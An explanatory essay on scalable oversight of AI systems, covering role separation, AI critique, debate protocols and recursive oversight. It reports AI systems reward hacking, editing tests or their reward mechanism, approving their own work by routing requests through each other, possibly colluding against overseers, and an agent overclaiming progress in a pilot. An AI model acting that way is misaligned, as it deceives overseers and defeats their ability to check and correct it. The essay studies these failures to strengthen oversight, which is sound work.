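# Role separation, debate and recursive oversight: how people might keep control of what AI systems produce

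## Why AI outputs are hard for people to check, and what has been proposed

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on how a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable system. An *overseer* is a person, or an AI system acting for a person, who decides whether to accept an *output*. An output is anything an AI system produces that someone may rely on, such as an answer, a program, a plan or a research report. The researchers who framed the problem in the 2010s were thinking mostly of future systems whose work would exceed human comprehension. Today, much of the pressure on overseers comes from the amount of output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

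*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no training in software engineering who built the software for a healthcare practice using coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code in a loop. The software handled note-taking, scheduling and payroll, with access control, backups and audits in the background. She could not have written it herself, and she could not realistically check it by reading all the code. Other agents reviewed the code, and nothing went live until she approved it.

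Her approval was a good check on part of the system, because she could open a page in a private test copy and see whether it did what she wanted. But she could not see whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished, so she relied on automated checks for those, and several were faulty. Some backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened without establishing that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without triggering an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result.

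So a person can approve an output without being able to judge it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension "meaningless". That seems too strong for the healthcare case. The operator understood little of the code, but she kept the agents away from production data and decided what went live, both of which limited the damage a bad output could do. Her sign-off was least reliable as a judgment that the parts she couldn't see worked.

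### How checking fails

Checking fails most plainly when the overseer lacks the skill to see an error. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagined an assistant that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code, and argued that people could not reliably tell whether it followed the user's intentions or was safe to run. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, asks how to review a real change of more than a million lines, made when Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Developers can struggle to tell correct AI work from incorrect and still feel confident in their verdicts, according to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were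 more likely to believe it was secure.

Skilled reviewers also miss errors for lack of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a study of a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number of approvals without a comment doubled. An approval without a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer missed an error, and the number of changes that developers later reversed rose more slowly than the number of changes overall. Still, one developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the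 volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does.

Other outputs are wrong but persuasive. Developers in the same interviews described code that had correct syntax and made sense line by line but conflicted with the design of the wider program. *Automation bias* makes such errors harder to catch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, define it as people's tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it.

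Training can make this problem worse, because developers train models on approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers also use *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), in which another model's verdicts are the reward. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a judge model gave eight separate verdicts on each solution to a mathematics problem, and a solution with six approvals earned a reward of 0.75.

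Both procedures measure whether the rater approved of an output, which only indirectly measures whether it is right. When approval and correctness differ, training favours approval. This leads to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn high scores by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better. In the ordinary RLAIF runs of Kenton and colleagues, the reward kept rising while the answers became less accurate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that if training removes the errors human reviewers notice, the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

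Reward hacking leaves the scorer unchanged, but an AI system may also alter the checks people use on it. Coding agents, for example, can edit the tests their own code has to pass. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which models went from flattering their users to modifying the mechanism that issued their reward.

When a system approves its own work, there is no independent check to interfere with. Splitting the work among several agents does not always solve this. According to an industry analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

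Finally, two checkers may share the same blind spots. If each of two reviewers misses one fault in five, and they miss them independently, both will miss only one fault in 25. If they miss the same faults, the second review catches nothing new. Researchers call this *correlated errors*, and it may have occurred in the healthcare case, where the agents that reviewed the code came from the same model family as the agent that wrote it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on a benchmark of 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised about the plain-language instruction files that steer coding agents. Each AI reviewer recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, so at least 88% were missed by all three. Instruction files call for an unusual amount of human judgment, so AI reviewers may do far better on ordinary code.

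### What people have proposed

*Role separation* is the rule that whoever produces an output does not also check it, approve it or control the means of checking. It comes from accounting, where it prevents one employee from both requesting and authorising a payment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) applies it to a system that improves its own prompts. The model that drafts a change never sees the evaluation software and cannot put its own draft into effect.

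In AI critique, one system, the *generator* (some papers say *proposer*), produces work, and a second, the *critic*, looks for faults in it. Sumner used at least two critics for every generator. The generator and critics were all copies of Claude. Each critic received only the new code, without the reasoning behind it, and was told to assume that the code was wrong.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a *judge*, the person or model that decides who wins, and each is rewarded for winning. The hope is that each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so that the judge can recognise flaws it could not have found alone. Some theorems support this under strong assumptions.

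In *recursive oversight*, people supervise hard outputs by making smaller judgments, using systems they have already checked to help them check the next, harder output. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes one version, recursive reward modelling, in which people supervise a model with help from an assistant that raises criticisms, and supervise the assistant in the same way.

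| Proposal | Failures it addresses | Failures it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Role separation | Self-approval; altering the checks | Lack of skill; lack of time; persuasive falsehoods; reward hacking; shared blind spots |
| AI critique | Lack of skill; lack of time; persuasive falsehoods | Altering the checks; shared blind spots |
| Debate | Lack of skill; persuasive falsehoods; reward hacking, if the verdicts serve as the training reward | Lack of time; altering the checks; faults that neither debater notices |
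| Recursive oversight | Lack of skill; lack of time; reward hacking, if the smaller judgments are sound | Altering the checks; shared blind spots, which can build up from step to step |

The middle column gives each method's purpose, but the evidence that the methods achieve those purposes is uneven. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate against recursive reward modelling for agents in real use. People can combine the methods, and probably have to, since only role separation addresses a system that alters its own checks. Shared blind spots are a problem for every method in the table. For difficult decisions, the healthcare operator gave the same brief to models from several companies, and no model could see the others' replies. That should help somewhat, though the models may still have learned from much the same data.

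### How researchers compare the methods

To tell whether debate helps a judge, an experimenter must compare it with how well the judge does without it. In *direct answering*, the judge answers the question alone. In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and nobody argues against it. In *open consultancy*, the system chooses which answer to defend. This is the closest of the three to ordinary life, where a person usually decides whether to accept a single model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

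How well debate appears to work depends on what it is compared with. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly on its own, as the one in an experiment by Recchia and colleagues did, a judge who always accepts its argument will score 75% under open consultancy but only 50% under ordinary consultancy. Debate can therefore beat ordinary consultancy much more easily, and Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that ordinary consultancy is probably a weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy because it lacks a critic without also forcing the model to defend an answer it would not have given.

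Experimenters also need a judge who is weaker than the debaters. They can create this gap through *information asymmetry*, in which the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a science-fiction story and showed the judge only their arguments and quotations that a software tool had matched to the text. With this setup, however, debate may help merely by giving the judge evidence. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks in studies where the judge can also read the passage.

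*Sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, instead uses a difference in expertise between two groups of people, with the model's ability falling between theirs. Non-experts use the model to try to reach the answers experts would give, and the experts take no part until they grade the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues, who ran a first simplified version in 2022, use the example of people with no medical training trying to get a model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a textbook. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that experts can check their results afterwards. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same design for people who ask a model to build software in everyday language.

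Many of these studies report a *performance gap recovered*, the share of the distance between a baseline and an upper reference score that a method closes. Burns and colleagues introduced the measure, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out as a fraction. In general terms:

performance gap recovered = (score with the method − baseline score) ÷ (upper reference score − baseline score)

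In the mathematics experiment of Kenton and colleagues, ordinary RLAIF reached a peak accuracy of 72.63%, training with debate reached 74.74%, and training on the correct answers reached 77.30%. Debate thus recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two methods, though this was only 2.11 of 4.67 percentage points. Readers cannot safely compare this percentage across papers, because the baselines differ. Kenton and colleagues measure from the score of a model trained by a rival method, while Burns and colleagues measure from the score of the weak supervisor, so any result above zero in their work means that the student model scored higher than its supervisor.

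### What each kind of evidence can answer

Proofs and arguments can establish what follows from their assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in a real workplace. The formal work on debate, for instance, treats the verifier as an efficient algorithm that consults a human a few times. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* contrasts this with everyday use, where the human is the verifier and may make mistakes when carrying out a check.

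Finding out whether a method helps people reach better verdicts takes experiments with people, but these are slow and usually small, so researchers often use weaker AI models in place of human judges. This allowed Kenton and colleagues to make about five million model calls across nine tasks for their 2024 paper. It also lets researchers study what happens to a model after long training on a judge's verdicts, which is hardly possible with human judges. But weaker models may not judge as people do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about scientific and technological discoveries raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the weaker AI judges showed no such correction.

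Observing working organisations is the only way to learn whether a method still works with deadlines, budgets and tired reviewers, but it is poor at isolating causes. Ferris and Bonilla can document which checks failed in one healthcare practice, but they had no second practice for comparison and do not claim that the workflow reduced defects. The findings also depend heavily on what the observer measures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends recording how often overseers detect a problem, how well they intervene and how much time and attention this takes, because observers cannot infer any of these from the presence of an approval step.

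## The argument for separating roles

The accounting rule behind role separation is called *separation of duties*, and it guards against honest mistakes as well as fraud. An employee who can order goods, confirm their arrival and pay for them can send money to a friend's company for goods that never existed, and nothing in the records will look wrong. If a different person does each job, the employee needs an accomplice to commit the fraud, and a mistake in one person's records is likely to conflict with someone else's records.

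Armed forces apply the same idea to nuclear weapons and call it the *two-person rule*. The two officers who launch an American Minuteman missile must both agree the order is genuine. The codes for checking it are kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Each also has a launch key, and the key slots are too far apart for one person to turn both keys at once.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) made separating roles a principle of computer security, which they called *separation of privilege*. In a passage quoted in Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005), they reasoned that a lock with two keys is safer because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

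Clark and Wilson brought the accountants' version of role separation into computer security in 1987, in a paper comparing military and commercial systems. They argued that military systems mostly protected secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing people from falsifying records. One of their rules was that whoever certifies a program for changing the accounts may not also run it. They conceded that employees who conspire can defeat such a rule, and suggested picking people at random for each operation so that conspirators could not count on working together.

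A coding agent can do all the jobs that accountants would divide among several people. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) describe agents that interpret a specification, write the program, write its tests and declare the result ready for release. They give three reasons to distrust that declaration. The agent may write whatever code passes the tests, whether or not it does what the user wanted. It may misread the specification and build the same mistake into both the program and the tests, so the program passes anyway. Or the program may be correct but the tests cover only the cases the agent thought of, so a later change can break other cases without anyone noticing.

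### Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied role separation to advanced AI in general. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that studies of superintelligence had typically pictured a single rational agent pursuing a goal. In 2023 he proposed the *open agency model* as an alternative. "Agency" here means an organisation in which different parties plan, approve, build and inspect.

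Suppose a company wants to build a factory, which is one of Drexler's examples. The work would go like this:

1. People give the goal, the budget and the deadline to several generators, which produce different plans. Most of these plans will go in the bin.
2. Separate critics compare the plans. One might estimate costs while another looks for safety problems.
3. People read the comparisons and choose a plan.
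4. Agents with narrow tasks carry it out in small increments, each with its own time limit and budget.
5. Other systems monitor the results and report to the people in charge, who can revise the plan before they release the next increment.

A single agent doing all this could hide its real plan. In an open agency, a generator has to write its plan clearly enough for other systems to carry it out, and critics can reject a plan that is badly explained. The generator can't carry out the plan itself, and the agents that do carry it out don't report on their own work. If a mistake goes unnoticed, it affects one increment, which people can often correct or reverse. Drexler hopes this would let people do ambitious work with AI systems that only "usually do approximately what humans intend".

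A reader commented on *the open agency model* that developers will probably make single agents write out their plans too, and that a written plan is not enough for safety in either case because people also need to know what is going on inside the model. The objection is fair, and the point about single agents seems right. An open agency differs from a single agent less in having a readable plan than in having others judge the plan and carry it out.

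The model also rests on a premise that has weakened. When Drexler proposed the model, language models mostly produced text on request, and he argued that they did not seek goals of their own. Developers now build many of them into agents that plan, act, test and retry in one loop. People can still give such an agent a narrow role, but they can't assume that the goal in its instructions is the only one it has. Drexler has still kept the structure. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes *agency architectures* as its answer to how people could use superintelligent systems without losing control. Drexler bases his case for them on how people already run large projects, and he offers no experimental evidence.

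### Four things that can be separate

Two roles can be separate in their prompts, their models, their permissions or their organisations. Each of these stops a different failure.

The easiest way to separate roles is to give one model two prompts, as Sumner did with Claude. The checker is a fresh copy, so it does not inherit the generator's misreadings. Sion and April also set the order of work. Their verifier first writes tests from the specification alone and freezes them. It then reads the program and adds tests aimed at likely weak points. When the program fails, the verifier sends the builder an example of the failure but not the test itself, because a builder that sees the tests can write code just to pass them. The verifier does not repair anything, since that would make it a second builder. In a small trial on three services, this kind of verifier caught 95% of 46 planted faults,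 while the builder's own tests caught 85%.

A fresh copy of a model still has the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots, so some people propose using different models. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners about how their organisations come to trust AI. One of them, a telecommunications architect, wanted one AI system to write the code and another to write the guardrails that constrain it. Otherwise, the architect said, "you test what you implemented and not what you should". But using different models doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) warns that two models with the same prompts, tools, data sources and incentives are merely redundant. A different model may also be worse at the job. In Sion and April's trial, a verifier from another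 company caught no more faults than the builder's own tests.

Neither measure helps if the generator can delete the tests. Separate permissions prevent this and also stop the generator from approving its own work. Dykstra says an agent that proposes a change should not control the approval policy, the log settings, the standard the tests apply or the list of things nobody has verified. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that AI agents rely on, bars people from publishing versions they wrote, even if they are authorised reviewers. The server enforces this rule, so users can't get round it by tampering with the software on their own computer. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) divides the power to act among more parts of the system. One layer proposes an action, another decides on it, a third issues the permission, and a checkpoint verifies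 the permission before anything happens. The book is explicitly conceptual and reports no empirical results.

The remaining failure is a conflict of interest. A company's test team may have its own models and permissions and still want the product to ship. Sion and April point out that a verifier rewarded when all the tests pass has the same incentive as the builder. Outside evaluators have less reason to ignore problems. Dykstra notes that security certification schemes such as the Common Criteria exist because no buyer of a complex product can understand it alone. But outside evaluators usually know the system less well than its developers do, and they may depend on those developers for access.

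A checker can be separate in all four ways and still rely on the generator's account of what it did. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) therefore proposes an evaluator that runs as its own process and checks databases, web statistics and the history of code changes directly, without ever reading the agent's transcript. If nothing has improved, the evaluator leaves a rejection notice that the agent must read before starting the next round.

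Park and Choi also ran a pilot in which an agent edited a sign-up page for simulated visitors. The agent said it had improved the page in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of rounds sign-ups had stayed level or fallen. A stronger model that read the new page and the changes, but not the sign-up figures, still approved many changes that made things worse. On a second task, where the text showed whether the work was done, that model stopped making this error. So an evaluator may need direct access to the world only when the evidence of success lies outside the text. Park and Choi describe the work as a preliminary draft, and the simulated visitors were a formula that calculated sign-ups from features of the page.

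### How much a second checker adds

Two checkers that each miss 20% of faults will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent. If their misses tend to coincide, the result depends on the correlation between them, *r*, which is 0 when there is no connection and 1 when they miss exactly the same faults. Where *p* is the share that each checker misses alone:

share missed by both = p² + r · p(1 − p)

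At r = 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second checker reduces the misses from 20% to 12%, whereas an independent one would reduce them to 4%.

With a third independent checker, the share of faults that all the checkers miss falls to 0.8%. If the checkers are correlated, the formula can't give this share, because *r* only describes pairs. With r = 0.5 for every pair, all three could miss anywhere from 4% to 12% of faults. In one simple model, the checkers always succeed or fail together on half of the faults and are independent on the other half. All three then miss 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 10.4%. In this model the third checker lowers the share missed by 1.6 percentage points, and adding more checkers can't bring it below 10%.

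| Number of checkers | Faults in 1,000 that all miss, if independent | The same at r = 0.5, on the simple model | The same at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Two | 40 | 120 | 200 |
| Three | 8 | 104 | 200 |
| Ten | Almost none | 100 | 200 |

A mediocre checker can therefore be a better addition than a good one. If the second checker misses 40% of faults, independently of the first, the two together miss 8%, compared with 12% for two better checkers whose misses are correlated. This favours adding a different kind of check. Dykstra suggests, for example, a set of tests that existed before the agent started work, or an ordinary program that analyses code by fixed rules.

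The calculation leaves out false alarms, which also add up. If three independent checkers each wrongly reject 5% of sound outputs, and any one of them can block a release, together they will block about 14% of sound outputs. In Sion and April's trial, every final program was correct, but the two-stage verifier's tests would have blocked 8 of 15, even after a correction for a defect in the testing software.

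The calculation also assumes that faults occur at random. A generator rewarded in training for getting past the checkers will tend to make the mistakes that all of them miss, so the true rate will be worse than the formula predicts.

### Objections and replies

Drexler expressly allows one model to fill every role. The roles can still be separate, because a role is defined by what a system sees and what it may do. One accountant can similarly keep the books of one firm and audit those of another. This works for controls based on prompts and permissions, since a copy that cannot edit the tests is under control whatever model it runs on. But the copies will share blind spots, and if training has given the model some unwanted aim, they will share that too. Using one model throughout therefore seems reasonable for low-stakes work but too risky for decisions that people can't reverse.

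Copies with a common aim might also cooperate against the overseer. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested AI, and concludes that people can "readily" avoid collusion among systems that only answer questions. The argument comes from elementary game theory. Colluders have to recognise each other, agree on a plan and trust that none of them will gain by exposing it. An overseer can make this harder by using many different models, blocking communication between them, wiping their memory between tasks and rewarding whichever one reports a fault. Clark and Wilson's random pairing of employees served the same purpose.

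"Readily" still seems optimistic. The argument is strongest for a large group of systems that cannot communicate, and much weaker for two very capable systems that interact at length, as they would in some forms of debate. Coding agents that work on the same project usually share files, and often messages too. No one has proved that advanced systems will collude or that they won't, so the overseer has to create conditions that discourage collusion and check that they hold.

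Separating roles may also spread responsibility so thin that nobody really checks. The generator can leave errors for the critic to find, the critic can assume that a person will read everything, and the person may approve after seeing two green ticks. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a design for agents that modify themselves, gives each part a separate duty. The generator proposes a change, the evaluation service measures it by a fixed procedure, and a governing authority decides which risks are acceptable. That makes it easier to find out which part failed. But as Dykstra observes, people can question or sanction a colleague who signs off on a change, whereas an agent's approval makes no one responsible unless the organisation has arranged it. A named person or office therefore needs to be responsible for each duty.

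Even with a perfect arrangement of AI roles, a person must still approve the result, and has no more time to do so than before. Sion and April propose changing what that person reads. Before any code exists, the person approves a contract that states what the verifier must demonstrate for each requirement. For example, an entry might state that no user can ever see another user's documents, and list the kinds of test that would count as evidence. At release, the person reads a report that marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the length of the program, so it should stay readable even when the code is too long to read. This approach is untested, because the trial produced no contracts or reports. Sion and April say a user study is still needed to show whether such a report improves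 people's decisions.

People can also make fewer decisions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* reserves human review for high-impact changes and for cases where the evaluator itself is in doubt. Dykstra wants people to decide in advance which actions an agent may take alone, which need review and which it may never take. An agent that defends a network might block suspicious traffic briefly on its own but need an operator's consent for a permanent change. This reduces the approver's workload, but much then depends on sorting the actions correctly in advance. If someone wrongly classifies an action as harmless, no person will look at it until something goes wrong.

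Finally, a single agent may be cheaper and faster. Drexler accepts this for narrow tasks such as playing board games or driving a car. For work on the scale of a factory or a new drug, he calls any gain in simplicity from merging the roles "illusory". That goes too far, because separate roles require extra computation. In Sion and April's trial, independent verification used between 67,000 and 126,000 extra tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each program. That is worthwhile for a payment system but wasteful for a script that someone will run once. Sion and April would require stronger evidence when the risk is higher. For a rule about who may read which documents, the verifier would plant errors in every access check and confirm that its tests caught them all. For a tool that formats text, a few ordinary examples would be enough.

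## What the theory of debate proves and assumes

Separating roles does little for a checker who cannot understand the output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for that situation and compared it to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether an expert's move is good, but can watch two experts play on from it and see who has the higher score at the end.

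### The rules

In its simplest form, debate works like this:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes each debater more likely to win.

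The debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as the best Go programs have done. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. If false answers kept losing during training, the model should have learned to give true ones.

Suppose someone asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The debate therefore continues until one debater can say nothing more that could change the judge's mind.

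Unlike in a debating society, nobody has to defend a position they think is false, and a debater can win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent made ten. The second rule keeps debates short, because the debaters follow one line of argument down to the point where they disagree most. But it works badly for some questions, because many sound conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They also want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and can show why.

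The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose two debaters can see a photograph of a cat but the judge can't. Bob says it shows a dog. Alice points to a small rectangle and says the cat's green eye is in the middle of it. Bob has to call the green spot a blade of grass, and then Alice asks why there is no green above or below it. Each lie commits Bob to further lies, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

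### Halving the dispute

A debate can settle a question that the judge has no time to investigate. In this example, Alice has audited 1,024 expense claims and reports that 412 of them break the company's rules, but the true number is 411. Bob has audited the same claims, and the judge has time to examine only one.

The judge asks Alice how many of the 412 are in each half of the pile. Her two numbers have to add up to 412, so at least one must be wrong. Say she answers 205 and 207, when the truth is 205 and 206. Bob picks the second half. Alice now has to divide her 207 between two piles of 256, and again at least one of her numbers must be wrong. After ten rounds, one expense claim is left. Alice has to say that it breaks the rules, but the judge looks at it and sees that it doesn't.

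If Alice had reported 411, Bob could not have found a false number, and the last expense claim would have matched her description. So Alice does best by telling the truth. The judge does ten simple additions and examines one item. A debate over a million claims would take 20 rounds, and one over a billion would take 30.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. It also works for a long simulation, where the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step.

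### The PSPACE theorem

The theorem in the 2018 paper covers a much wider range of problems. It replaces the human judge with a *polynomial-time* algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a feasible computation. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go if the number of moves is limited.

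The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. Irving and colleagues present it as the top of a ladder:

| What the judge does | Problems within reach | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question alone | P: problems that are easy to solve | Imitating human answers |
| Checks one proposed answer | NP: problems whose solutions are easy to check | Rewarding outputs that people approve |
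| Decides after one argument and one reply | Σ₂P, a level above NP | A game of two turns |
| Decides after polynomially many turns | PSPACE | Debate |

The proof is short. Write *q* for the question, *x₀*, *x₁* and so on for the statements, and *H* for the judge. Alice can force a win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice can choose an opening statement so that, whatever Bob replies at each turn, she can answer in a way that leads the judge to say yes. Complexity theorists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form, so Irving and colleagues only had to assign the turns to two debaters.

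The most important assumption is that both debaters play optimally. Alice must always find the winning statement if there is one, and Bob must always find the best reply. Even with only two options per turn, a 100-turn debate could go about 10³⁰ ways. In the prime-counting example, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues knew of needs roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps to count the primes of up to 200 bits. No computer can do that, and a Bob who can't count the primes doesn't know which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues therefore call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

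Even where good play is possible, training still has to produce it. Irving and colleagues worry that debaters might become honest, forget how to deal with liars because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the next one.

Their experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw a whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small image classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The test was demanding because the dishonest debater played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and had to fool the judge in only one.

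The liar did much better when it did not have to name a digit in advance. The honest side then won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four, which supports the rule that debaters state their answers first. Successful lies also tended to involve the digits 8 and 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so the rules kept an honest debater from refuting a false claim of 8 by pointing to the blank space where an 8 would have had a line.

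We can learn little about training from the experiment, because the debaters were not trained. Instead, a search program that could consult the judge freely chose their moves, trying 10,000 continuations before each one. That comes close to optimal play in a six-move game, but nobody can search the possible arguments about a medical diagnosis this way.

### Obfuscated arguments

A few years later, Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Irving, who had hired her, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that she repeatedly found ways for dishonest debaters to win and changed the rules to stop them. Then she found one she couldn't stop, which she and Christiano described in *Debate Update* (2020) as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

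The dishonest debater gives a long, complicated argument in which every step looks plausible and at least one is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find a false step. The dishonest debater can't find one either, but only needs to say that an opponent who knew of a flaw could point to it.

Halving the dispute no longer helps if Bob has to guess which half is wrong. In the expense audit, he knew because he had counted that half. If he guesses at each halving of a 1,024-step argument, he will arrive at the bad step once in 1,024 debates on average.

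For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible divisors into two ranges and says that neither contains a divisor. Bob can run a quick test which proves that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal any divisor, and finding one is far harder. So he knows that Alice is lying but not which range to challenge. He could still win by showing the judge the test, but for many other questions no such shortcut exists.

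The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments. If a debater could win just by claiming that there is a flaw somewhere, a dishonest one could defeat any true conclusion that takes many steps to establish.

This doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem, since an optimal debater would find the flaw. But debate relies on the hope that telling a lie is harder than refuting it, and here it is easier. Later experiments don't show that the problem has gone away. Irving says in comments on an online forum that most of them were too weak to detect it.

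### Protocols that ask less of the honest debater

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest side can win with realistic computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater's work and the judge's are feasible.

They treat the task as a long computation that occasionally requires a human judgment, such as a literature review made up of 50,000 small decisions about which studies to include and how to classify them. In the basic version, Alice writes out every step. Bob either accepts her work or points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If they are honest, Alice only has to do the review properly and Bob only has to repeat it. The correct side always has a higher expected score than its opponent, even if the opponent has far more computing power.

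Alice can't hide a flaw from Bob in this protocol, because she has to write down every step in a form he can check. But this limits the protocol to tasks that someone can write out in full. A radiologist may see that a shadow on a scan is harmless without being able to list the steps behind that judgment, and much of what AI models have learned may be similar. If Alice has to break such a judgment into smaller claims that are also hard to check, she can obfuscate again.

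The same three researchers took on this harder case in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their protocol gives the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims that together support it.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
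4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can check directly.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose again that Alice's argument has 1,024 steps, that one of them is false, and that neither debater knows which. Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. That implies about one false step in the whole argument, which is enough to cast doubt on a conclusion that depends on every step. Alice's ignorance of the flaw no longer protects her, because to beat Bob she has to name a step where his estimate is badly wrong, and she doesn't know of one.

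The protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only if Alice's argument is *stable*, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. Suppose all 1,024 steps are true, but Bob is dishonest and gives each a probability of 99.9%. Each estimate is almost exactly right, so Alice has little to gain from challenging any of them, but together they make her true conclusion look doubtful. This problem affects long chains that fail if any link fails, but not conclusions that rest on several independent lines of evidence. Mathematical proofs and computer programs are often chains of this kind.

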